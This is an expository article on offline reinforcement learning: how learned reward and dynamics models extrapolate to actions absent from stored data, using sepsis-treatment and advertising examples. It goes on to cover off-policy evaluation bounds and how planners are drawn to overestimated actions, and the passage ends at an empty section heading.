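# Learned reward and dynamics models that never see an action, and the limits on improving a policy from stored data

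## What are a stored dataset, a learned model and coverage?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with making a series of decisions so that their total result over time is as good as possible. In most of its methods, a program acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to learn to decide better using only a fixed record of decisions that other people or programs made and what followed. Many offline methods fit models to this record to predict the results of actions, then choose the actions with the best predictions. But the record contains results only for the actions that were taken, so the models have to extrapolate to predict the results of any others.

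### A hospital's records as a stored dataset

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to the intensive-care records of 19,275 sepsis patients. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and each treatment into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, which makes 25 possible combinations.

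The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, here drawn from 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the combination of doses for the next four hours. The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate outcome. It is zero for every block until the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each action. The doctors' unwritten policy, which produced the data, is called the *behaviour policy*.

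The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Later rewards usually count for less, because a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of waiting. Gottesman and colleagues calculate the value of the policy followed by the doctors in their record. With +100 for survival, −100 for death and 21% of patients dying, the average final reward is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. The average stay lasts 13 blocks and the discount factor is 0.95, so discounting multiplies the reward by 0.95¹³, or roughly a half, which gives a value of about 30. The value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

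Each four-hour block becomes one entry containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A *stored dataset* is a collection of these entries that the algorithm cannot add to.

That last condition separates offline learning from online learning, or learning by trial. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference. An online learner collects data with its current policy, updates the policy and collects again. Some online learners also reuse data from their earlier policies, but they keep collecting. An offline learner gets its dataset once, and its policy is used in the real world only after training has finished. The difference matters most when an estimate is wrong. An online learner that overrates an action will try it, get a poor result and lower the estimate. An offline learner can keep the same mistake until deployment because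 the dataset contains no evidence against it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline coverage as "inherited, not constructed", meaning that the learner cannot extend it by collecting more data.

People accept this handicap because trials can be dangerous or expensive. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build, so experiments have to involve real people. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe their work with the technology company ByteDance on a system that pays app users a small bonus for watching an advertisement. Every experiment with the size of the bonus costs money.

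### What the two models predict, and how a planner uses them

A *reward model* takes a state and an action and predicts the reward. A *dynamics model* takes the same input and predicts the next state, often by giving a probability for each possible one. In language-model training, the state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the reward model scores the response. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a maze. One imagined route reaches the goal in 3 steps by cutting through a wall, and another goes round it in 7. Someone judging success at the task may well prefer the short route, and a reward model trained on such judgements will score it highly. The dynamics model is the one that predicts whether anything can pass through the wall.

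Fitting either model is ordinary supervised learning. For the reward model, one can adjust the parameters to minimize the sum of (predicted reward − recorded reward)² over all entries. For the dynamics model, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, suggest maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under the model. With few states, this amounts to counting. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) grouped the patients from 36,570 hospital stays into 60 states. The daily decision was whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that drains excess fluid. If 100 patients in one state received the drug and 30 of them were in a certain other state the next day, the estimated probability of that move is 0.3. Both kinds of fitting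 use only the entries in the dataset, so training does not penalize a wild prediction for an action that nobody took.

A *planner* compares actions by their predicted outcomes. For a single decision it can query the reward model about each action and take the highest score. For several decisions it starts from the current state, supposes a first action, takes the predicted reward and the predicted next state, supposes a second action there, and so on. With γ for the discount factor, the score of a sequence is

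predicted reward 1 + γ × predicted reward 2 + γ² × predicted reward 3 + …

and often a predicted value comes at the end, to stand for everything beyond the last step. From the second step on, the inputs are themselves predictions. The number of sequences also grows fast: 25 dose combinations over three blocks make 25³ = 15,625, and few of these will have a counterpart in the record for any one kind of patient.

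A dynamics model used this way, often with a reward or value predictor attached, is called a *world model*. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two uses besides planning: training a policy on imagined experience and testing a policy before deployment. A policy trained on imagined experience can retain errors from that experience even if it never queries the model again.

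### Support, density ratio, coverage and regret

Suppose the record has 1,000 entries for one state, a very sick patient with low blood pressure. The doctors gave a high dose of vasopressor 900 times, a medium dose 80 times and a low dose 20 times, and they never withheld the drug. The estimated behaviour policy in this state therefore gives these four actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.

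The *support* of the behaviour policy is the set of state-action pairs that it gives more than zero probability. For these very sick patients, the support includes the three doses but not withholding the drug. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call the pairs outside the support blind spots. They measure the total probability that a new policy gives to blind spots, averaged over states. A policy that withholds the drug from three in ten of these patients gives blind spots a probability of 0.3 in this state.

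The *density ratio* is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's. For a policy that always gives the high dose, it is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. For one that always gives the low dose, it is 1 / 0.02 = 50, so each recorded low-dose patient has to represent 50. For one that always withholds the drug, it is 1 / 0, which Jiang and Xie count as infinite.

*Coverage* concerns the whole course of treatment, because a new policy also changes which states the patients end up in. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the usual measure. Each state-action pair has a ratio, its share of the new policy's visits divided by its share of the dataset, and the measure is the largest of these ratios. If a policy would make 10% of its visits to a pair that fills 0.1% of the dataset, the measure is at least 100, and the dataset contains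 little information about that policy. This number would be most useful for the best possible policy, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that nobody can compute it exactly, because the best policy is still unknown.

Counting pairs rather than whole sequences makes a large difference to the measure. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability. A new policy that always takes the first action has a density ratio of 2 at every step. Over 20 steps, the ratio for pairs stays at 2, but the ratio for the full sequence is 2²⁰, about a million, even though half of all the entries show that action.

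*Regret* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy chosen. Suppose a survival counts as 1 and a death as 0, and the true survival rates for the very sick patient are 70% on the high dose, 78% on the medium dose, 74% on the low dose and 45% without the drug. Choosing the high dose then has a regret of 0.08, and withholding the drug has a regret of 0.33. Regret doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so withholding the drug would still have a regret of 0.33 if the model had predicted 85% survival without it.

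### Three kinds of missing data

People often run together three situations that differ in what the record can offer. The table continues the invented example.

| Action for the very sick patient | Entries in this state | Entries in other states | Density ratio if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug the hospital never stocked | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| No vasopressor | 0 | thousands | infinite |
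| Low dose of vasopressor | 20 | thousands | 50 |

The dataset has no records of a drug that the hospital never stocked. It also has none for doses above the largest one recorded, but the model can at least extrapolate to those from the lower doses.

Withholding vasopressors is common, but only among milder cases. The record has many examples of the action and many of the state, but none of the two together. The density ratio is as bad as for the unknown drug, but a learned model can extrapolate from the milder patients, correctly or not. This gap is also the easiest to overlook, because a tally of the whole dataset hides it. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) reports such a tally for a sepsis record, in which the most common of the 25 dose combinations accounted for 27.1% of visits and the least common for 1.9%. All 25 were therefore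 present, but those shares mix patients of every severity and don't show whether the sickest ever received the smallest doses. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid this problem by defining unsupported actions separately for each state. Likewise, an *unseen action* here means one that is absent from the record in the state in question, whether or not it appears in other states.

The low dose is a *rare action*. If 14 of its 20 patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. For 900 patients with the same survival rate, the margin is 3 points. More records from the same doctors would narrow the low dose's margin, but they wouldn't fill the parts of the table with zero patients unless the doctors changed their habits. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, make the same distinction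 for robot world models, though they use "support" more loosely, to mean how well the data cover a planner's decisions. They write that giving extra weight to a few entries can help where support is low, but that there is nothing to reweight where the behaviour policy never takes an action.

The distinction between rare and unseen actions is less sharp in practice than in the table. If doctors choose a dose one time in a hundred, the probability that 50 entries contain no example of it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The dose then has support but is unseen, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether doctors choose it rarely or never.

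Coverage also depends on what counts as the same state. With 47 features, hardly any two patients match exactly, so strictly speaking nearly every action is new for the state in which it is taken. Lee and colleagues use 60 states, each with about 3,770 daily windows on average in their development data. This makes actions easy to count but treats rather different patients as the same. Kidambi and colleagues don't require an exact match. They call a state-action pair known if the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to lie within a set distance of the true ones. A pair that never appears in the record can qualify if enough similar pairs appear there.

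### When rewards are scarcer than transitions

The two models can have different coverage. Any entry that shows what happened next can train a dynamics model, but a reward model needs entries with a reward, which a person sometimes has to add by hand. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot learning to cut an onion. It has a few labelled attempts and a lot of unlabelled data from picking up onions or cutting carrots. For each state-action pair, the paper tracks the fraction of entries that have a label. In the hospital, monitors log the next state automatically, but the long-term outcome may need a follow-up call. If the calls reached 5 of the 20 low-dose patients, that fraction is 0.25, and the reward model has 5 entries where the dynamics model has 20. If the calls reached none, the reward model has no entries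 for the low dose, while the dynamics model still has 20. Yu and colleagues found that giving unlabelled entries a reward of zero could work better than filling in their rewards with a learned model, mainly where the unlabelled data were plentiful or of low quality.

A gap like this can also occur within a single reward model. Zhao and colleagues' model for advertising bonuses has three parts, which predict the chance that the user accepts the offer and the advertisement appears, the chance that the user then watches to the end, and the revenue from an advertisement that appears. With a 40% chance of acceptance, a 90% chance of completion, revenue of 10 cents and a bonus of 5 cents, the expected profit is 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.2 cents. The first part trains on every offer in the log, but the other two train only on offers that led to an advertisement. For bonuses so small that nearly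 everybody declines, the log can contain a lot of data on acceptance and very little on revenue.

Some rewards don't need to be learned. Kim and colleagues score a simulated robot arm by comparing the final position of its tip with the target, so in their setup only the predictions of where the arm will end up can be wrong.

### Why improvement leads to the thin parts of the record

A policy that copies the doctors exactly has a density ratio of 1 for everything it does and the same value as theirs, about 30. To do better, a policy has to choose differently somewhere, which is why Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not show. The more the policy's choices differ from the doctors', the fewer entries there are to check them against. How much improvement a given record can support has its own theory, but the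 hospital studies already show this tension in practice.

Lee and colleagues restricted the learned policy to actions that clinicians were reasonably likely to take, and left the decision to the clinicians wherever the choice seemed to make little difference. The final policy left the decision to them in 36 of the 60 states, matched their majority choice in 22 and clearly departed from it in 2. For the cases where it departed, Lee and colleagues estimated that mortality would fall from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

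Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm with fewer constraints tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the usual options had poor recorded results, while minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely or never tried, had no recorded failures. A model fitted to the sepsis data estimated the value of a learned policy at about 70, but the value would have been only about 50 even if no patient had died and stays had kept their usual length.

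## What does a model predict for an action it has never seen?

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 records from a single state, every reward is either 0 or 1. The behaviour policy took action A 950 times and action B 50 times, and never took action C. The reward was 1 for 475 of the A decisions and 30 of the B decisions.

| Action | Records | Mean reward | Standard error | Range for the true mean (95% for A and B) |
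|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| B | 50 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| C | 0 | none | none | 0 to 1 |

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true mean. For n rewards of 0 or 1 with mean p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives √(0.5 × 0.5/950) ≈ 0.016 for A and √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069 for B. B's sample mean is 0.10 higher than A's, but that difference has a standard error of about 0.071, so A may well be the better action. More records from the same policy would show which is better.

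They would not help with C, whose range is 0 to 1 only because the reward is defined that way. Statisticians say that the mean reward of C is not *identified*, meaning that different values fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is. C lacks support, which statisticians call *overlap* or *positivity*. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) call the violation structural when an action has zero probability, as C does, and practical when it is only very rare.

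### Two models that agree on every record

Suppose two reward models both predict 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, but one predicts 0.10 for C and the other predicts 0.90. The squared errors add up to 237.5 over the A records and 12 over the B records, so both models have a training loss of 249.5. No model can have a lower loss, because 0.50 and 0.60 are the mean rewards for A and B, and the mean minimizes squared error. The loss has no term for C, so training does not favor either model.

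Dynamics models have the same problem, because maximum likelihood scores a model only on the next states that followed recorded actions. In *AnyGoal*, a study of world models trained on expert demonstrations, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write that models that agree throughout the training data may still disagree on new combinations of states and actions.

A trained model still outputs a number for C, and how it produces that number depends on the kind of model.

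### What fills the gap

A table of running averages predicts its starting value for an action it has never seen, because an action's average changes only when a record of that action arrives. If action C never appears in the data, it looks like the worst action when the table starts at 0 and the best when it starts at 1.

A linear model predicts the reward of an unseen action from features it shares with the recorded actions. Suppose A, B and C are doses of 1, 2 and 3 units, and the recorded mean rewards are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The straight line through these means rises by 0.10 per unit, so it gives 0.70 for C. At a dose of 8 it would give 1.20, which is impossible for a reward that cannot exceed 1. The curve 0.5 + 0.1(x − 1) − 0.3(x − 1)(x − 2), where x is the dose, passes through the same two means but gives 0.10 for C. The prediction therefore depends on the choice of a straight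 line, and two recorded doses are too few to test that choice.

A model can also use features of the state to predict the result of an action it has never seen in a given state. In the earlier hospital example, doctors never withheld vasopressors from the sickest patients but often withheld them from milder cases. Suppose 95% of the milder patients survived on the low dose and 97% without the drug. A model that adds one effect for the state and one for the action applies the same 2-point advantage to the sickest patients, because it has no term for the possibility that they need the drug more. Their survival rate on the low dose is 74%, so the model predicts 76% without the drug, while the true rate in the example is 45%.

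Such borrowing is sometimes right. Nam and colleagues describe one favourable case, in which each part of the next state depends on only a few of the inputs. For example, when a robot's arm moves freely, its final position depends on its starting position and the command, not on where a block lies on the table. The training data may then include everything relevant to the arm's movement, even if the full combination of arm position, command and block position is new. Once the arm touches the block, the effect of the command also depends on the block, so this no longer holds.

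Neural networks often extend the last trend in the data. Many consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that training places the joints between these pieces where they reduce the error. Training measures no error beyond the last data point, so it has no reason to add a joint there, and the outermost piece continues indefinitely. The paper illustrates the effect of training data with networks that fit x² between −3 and 3. If the last piece of such a network joined the correct values at 2.5 and 3, it would have a slope of 5.5 and predict 25.5 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

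*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) applies this to networks that predict the value of actions. It separates unseen actions that lie between recorded ones from those outside their range, and finds extrapolation much harder outside. No data constrain the predictions there, so the error can keep growing with distance. Many reward models squash their output to between 0 and 1, which limits the size of the error, but the predictions can still be overconfident. With the usual logistic function, a line fitted to only two doses, 1 and 2, predicts 0.69 at dose 3 and a near-certain 0.97 at dose 10.

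*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found some evidence of a milder pattern, in which predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. That constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. In the example with three actions, the best such prediction is the overall mean reward, 505/1,000 or 0.505. Predicting 0.505 for C would be fairly harmless if C were an average action, but it is no better supported than 0.70. *Exactness at Inference* treats drifting to a constant and continuing in a straight line as separate regimes, and which one applies depends on how the network represents its inputs.

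If actions are unordered categories, a network commonly has a separate input for each, set to 1 when the action is present and 0 otherwise. If action C never appears in the dataset, its input is always 0 during training, so prediction errors never change its weights. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalizes large weights. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can therefore rank C differently.

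A more flexible model doesn't solve this. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that where the data contain little local information, flexible regression doesn't add any, while simpler parametric models predict from an assumed shape.

### How a model can stop using its action input

The models so far distinguish A from B, but a model can also fit the data well while ignoring the action. If it predicts the overall mean of 0.505 for every action, its squared errors total 249.975, compared with 249.5 for the model that uses the action. The loss is only 0.2% higher because 95% of the records show the same action.

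Nam and colleagues give the general form for dynamics models. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, and let π(a | s) be the behaviour policy's probability of that action. The stored dataset then shows next states with the probability

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

This is an average over actions, in which each action counts as much as the behaviour policy used it. A learned model T̂ can degenerate into

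T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

The action a is an input on the left but does not appear on the right, so the model predicts what usually happens next under the behaviour policy. In the example, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.505, and the model predicts this value for C as well.

In Push-T, one of their environments, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target, so in expert demonstrations an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can predict those movements from the positions alone. If it is then given an action that moves the agent away, it may still predict that the agent gets closer.

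In the extreme case, the behaviour policy takes exactly one action in each state, and a model can ignore the action without increasing its training loss. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this for predictors of success and failure in *World Models Dream of Success*. They start with any predictor that uses the state and the action, and replace its action input with the action the behaviour policy would have taken in that state. The new predictor depends only on the state, and it has the same training loss because the two actions are identical in every record.

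The proof shows that such a model is consistent with the data, but not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the network shares parameters across states and so may learn what the action does from related states. To test whether a trained model uses the action, Nam and colleagues keep the state fixed, replace the recorded action with others and measure how much the prediction changes. They found smaller changes in regions where the demonstrations strongly favoured certain actions. This fits the explanation, but a small change isn't necessarily an error, since the action makes little difference in some states.

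A model can't fit the data well by ignoring the action if different actions had different results in the same state. Suppose one action succeeded and another failed. A predictor that sees only the state must give both the same chance of success, and under the logistic loss that Xu and colleagues use, its best prediction is one half. Its loss on the pair is then at least 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring that loss close to zero, so the training loss favours it. In the example, such comparisons exist between A and B, but using them lowers the training loss only slightly because there are just 50 records of B. There are no such comparisons for C.

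### When the records make every action look good

Even an action with plenty of records can have a misleading average outcome if the behaviour policy used information that the dataset leaves out. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a door with two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which opens the door 60% of the time, rather than B, which opens it 40% of the time.

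Now suppose the learner has only a record of another person's presses, without the colour of the light. If that person was colour-blind too and pressed both buttons, the success rates in the record are right. If the person could see the colour and always pressed the correct button, the record shows 100% success for both A and B. If the person pressed the correct button nine times out of ten, the record shows 93% for A and 86% for B. The ranking happens to be correct here, but both figures are far too high for somebody who cannot see the colour.

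Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that a hidden factor affects both the choice and the result. It can also corrupt a dynamics model. Gasse and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learns from human drivers whose view is wider than its camera's. The drivers brake when they see a person waiting to cross, and the person enters the camera's view only afterwards. A naive model learns that braking makes people appear in front of the car, and a planner designed to avoid collisions may therefore never brake.

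Recording the hidden factor solves the problem only if there is enough overlap. With the colour of the light in the record, the success rate of a button is

P(red) × P(opens | red, button) + P(green) × P(opens | green, button)

For the person who was right nine times out of ten, all four combinations of colour and button occur, and the formula gives the correct 60% and 40%. The person who was always right never pressed A under a green light. For A, the formula is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × an unknown number, so the result can be anything from 0.6 to 1. For B, the range is 0.4 to 1, so better recording avoids the wrong answer but leaves only a range for each button.

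The same doubt applies to the 1,000 records. If the behaviour policy chose B only when some unrecorded sign showed that B would be rewarded, then 0.60 overstates B's mean reward over all 1,000 decisions. Without any assumption about how the policy chose, we know only that B earned 30 rewards in 50 decisions, and it might or might not have earned one in each of the other 950. B's mean over all 1,000 then lies between 0.03 and 0.98, and A's between 0.475 and 0.525. Susmann and colleagues credit worst-case bounds of this kind to work by Manski in 1990 and Robins in 1989. They point out that such bounds on the difference between two treatments always include zero, so they can never show which is better. Here, B's mean minus A's lies between −0.495 and 0.505.

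The rest of the example assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced the choice of action. The means for A and B are then reliable to within their standard errors, and C is the only action without data.

C's absence from the log may be evidence about its reward. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that the policies that produce such logs tend to avoid actions with low rewards, because bad actions annoy users. If C was left out for this reason, it is probably worse than average. But a company may also have left C out because it was new or expensive to try, and we can't tell from the logged rewards which explanation is right.

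### Why held-out error misses the gap

The usual check on a learned model is to keep some records out of training and measure the error on them. If we set aside 200 of the 1,000 records at random, about 190 will show A, about 10 will show B and none will show C, so the model that predicts 0.10 for C and the model that predicts 0.90 get the same score. Repeating the test with other random splits doesn't help, because every split comes from the same behaviour policy.

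The test is also poor at detecting a model that ignores its action input. The expected squared error per record is 0.2495 for the model that uses the action and just under 0.25 for the one that does not. With 200 records, random variation in that comparison is about three times the difference.

One can make the test harder by removing every B record from training and checking the model's prediction for B. This measures extrapolation, and a bad result is a good reason to distrust the model. A good result shows that the model extrapolated correctly from A to B, but it could still be wrong about C.

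For decisions over several steps, the error that matters is the model's error along the path the new policy would take. In *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study aimed at industrial systems such as turbines, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) give a formula for this error. They explain that nobody can calculate it from the dataset, because it compares predicted next states with real ones under the new policy, and the dataset has real next states only under the old one. They conclude that there is no reliable way to choose between trained policies without access to the real system.

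### Why importance weighting and doubly robust estimates cannot fill it

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a new policy from records that another policy produced. Its two standard tools were designed to correct for the difference between the policies.

*Importance weighting* multiplies each recorded reward by the density ratio of its action and averages the results. For a policy that always takes B, the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20 for B records and 0 for A records. The estimate is 30 × 20/1,000 = 0.60, which is correct. No record contains C, so for a policy that always takes C, every ratio is 0 and the estimate is 0 regardless of C's true value.

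A policy that takes B and C half the time each has a ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10 on the B records and an estimated value of 0.30. If B's mean is right, the true value is 0.30 plus half of C's mean reward. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimate falls short by exactly the reward that the new policy would earn, on average, from unsupported actions.

The method in effect assumes a reward of 0 for C, and whether that is cautious or reckless depends on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which action is best, but it lowers the mean for A to −0.50 and the mean for B to −0.40. The estimate for C stays at 0, so the method now ranks C highest. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted rewards in this way, from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the method learned much worse policies. They also show that, with rewards between −1 and 0, the method may rank a policy with a value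 of −0.7 above one with a value of −0.1, even with infinite data, if the worse policy takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time.

We can measure the gap by averaging the weights, which are density ratios. With full support, they average 1 over many records. For the policy that mixes B and C, they average 50 × 10/1,000 = 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that the policy gives to C. A common variant divides the estimate by this average, which turns 0.30 into 0.60 and so assumes that C is exactly as good as B.

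A *doubly robust* estimate combines weighting with a reward model. It takes the model's average prediction for the new policy and adds a correction, which is the average of density ratio × (recorded reward − predicted reward). It is called doubly robust because it is right in the long run if either the ratios or the model are right, but this guarantee requires support. For a policy that always takes C, every ratio in the correction is 0, so the estimate is just the model's prediction for C, which is 0.10 with one of the two models above and 0.90 with the other.

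Relying on a reward model for unseen actions can still work well when the model extrapolates well. Sachdeva and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where each action was a choice of class. They created unsupported actions by setting every action probability below 1% to zero. Their reward model was quite good, and the doubly robust method did well. When they trained the reward model on fewer input features, the methods that relied on it did substantially worse. They could measure this because they knew the correct class of every photograph, and therefore the reward for every action, including those missing from the log. A stored dataset lacks the rewards for missing actions, and Sachdeva and colleagues note that the doubly robust method has no safeguard against a reward model that is wrong about unsupported actions.

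### What the records can say about unseen actions

The value of a policy that sometimes takes C should be estimated as a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into the part from supported actions and the part from unsupported ones. They estimate the supported part in the usual way and give the unsupported part its lowest and highest possible values. For the policy that mixes B and C, the supported part is 0.30 and the unsupported part lies between 0 and 0.50, so the range is 0.30 to 0.80, apart from the sampling error in B. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the probability that the policy takes an unsupported action.

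The range can be narrow enough to be useful when the gap is small. Susmann and colleagues apply the same idea to the average effect of a medical treatment. Suppose 10% of patients never receive a treatment and half of these patients recover. Among the other 90%, the treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points. For the untreated group, the effect could be anywhere from −50 to +50 points, so the average over everyone lies between 13 and 23 points. This is a clear benefit, even though the effect on one patient in ten is unknown. The method can also treat very rare actions as if they never appeared in the data, which widens the worst-case part but removes some very noisy estimates.

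If the policy always chooses C, the range is again 0 to 1, and only a further assumption can narrow it. One fairly mild assumption is that similar inputs have similar results. A *Lipschitz* condition makes this precise by limiting how fast the true mean can change with distance. Khan and colleagues apply it to the same action in similar states, and Koo and colleagues apply it to doses as well. If A, B and C are doses 1, 2 and 3 and the limit is 0.2 per unit, C's mean must be within 0.2 of B's 0.60, so it lies between 0.40 and 0.80. With a limit of 0.1 the range is 0.50 to 0.70, and with a limit of 0.5 it is 0.10 to 1.

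The data give a rough guide to the limit but cannot confirm it. A and B differ by 0.10 over one unit, so if their means are right, the limit must be at least 0.1 per unit. The true mean could still drop sharply between doses 2 and 3. Koo and colleagues use the fitted model's slopes inside the well-covered region as a benchmark and report results for several limits around it. Readers can then see how much a conclusion depends on the assumption, which they could not tell from a single prediction of 0.70.

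Stronger assumptions can produce a single answer. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) studies cases such as a cut-off score above which everyone receives a treatment and below which nobody does. It notes that researchers could previously identify the average effect in such cases only under strong linearity assumptions. It offers weaker ones, but some assumption still has to connect the people on either side of the cut-off. *DOLCE* (2025) describes the alternative of evaluating a different policy that stays within the support. The result is well defined but, as Koo and colleagues point out, answers a different question from the original one.

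Koo and colleagues applied their method to data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers. Five of the seven pesticide classes had a correlation above 0.8 with another class, so women with high exposure to one usually had high exposure to another. Recorded exposures to each pesticide individually covered a wide range, but a policy that lowered only some of them would create combinations with few or no records. Under standard methods, which assume overlap, some exposures appeared protective. Those associations were no longer supported once the analysis allowed the outcome to vary even modestly outside the region that the data covered.

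## Why does planning seek out the model's errors?

A wrong prediction for an unseen action does harm only if it changes a decision. But a planner picks the action with the highest prediction, and the highest predictions are more likely than the rest to be too high, even when the model's errors average zero.

### Picking the best of many guesses

Suppose a state has one well-measured action worth 0.6 and 100 unseen actions each truly worth 0.3. The model's errors for the unseen actions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Any one unseen action has only a 7% chance of being predicted to be worth more than 0.6, because its error would have to exceed 1.5 standard deviations. But the chance that at least one of the 100 is predicted to be worth more than 0.6 is 99.9%, and the highest prediction among them averages about 0.80. A planner that picks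 the action with the highest prediction will therefore almost always choose an unseen action and get 0.3, which is 0.3 less than the well-measured action would have earned.

| Unseen actions | Average highest prediction among them | Chance that it exceeds 0.6 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 7% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 99.9% | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 1.03 | almost 100% | 0.30 |

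The last row uses a simulation from *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* (Su Jianlin, 苏剑林, 2025), in which the highest of 4,096 errors averaged 3.63 standard deviations. With n candidates, this average grows roughly like √(2 log n) for large n, so each additional candidate raises it by less. Regret stops growing much earlier, because the planner can't do worse than 0.3 in this example.

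*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the action with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen action's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best action's, and the best action's averages zero.

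The size of the effect depends on how independent the errors are. If the model made the same error on all 100 unseen actions, either all of their estimates would exceed 0.6 or none would, and the chance of a bad choice would fall back to 7%. Learned models fall between fully independent and identical errors, since they tend to make similar errors on similar actions.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the value. Someone who knew that unseen actions are usually worth about 0.3 would lower the 0.80 estimate substantially. Ben-Haim asks where such probabilities come from, and the stored dataset provides no good basis for them when the actions are unseen.

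### Grading a policy with the model that chose it

A report can also present the 0.80 as the policy's expected benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two had estimated the gains with a predictive model.

To see how wrong estimates based on predicted outcomes can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. The simulation resembled a real application, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%, and estimates of that size don't by themselves show whether the assignments help. After Bastani and colleagues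 shared their criticism, one of the original research teams established gains with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

One safeguard is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on different records. This works if the two models' errors are independent. In the example with 100 unseen actions, the second model's average prediction for the chosen action would then be 0.3, which would expose the mistake. But both models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Bastani and colleagues show that *regularization*, which keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit noise, can cause this by pulling predictions towards zero where data are thin. With rewards between −1 and 0, where importance weighting also went wrong, two such models will both overrate the actions with the least data.

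### From one wrong step to the next

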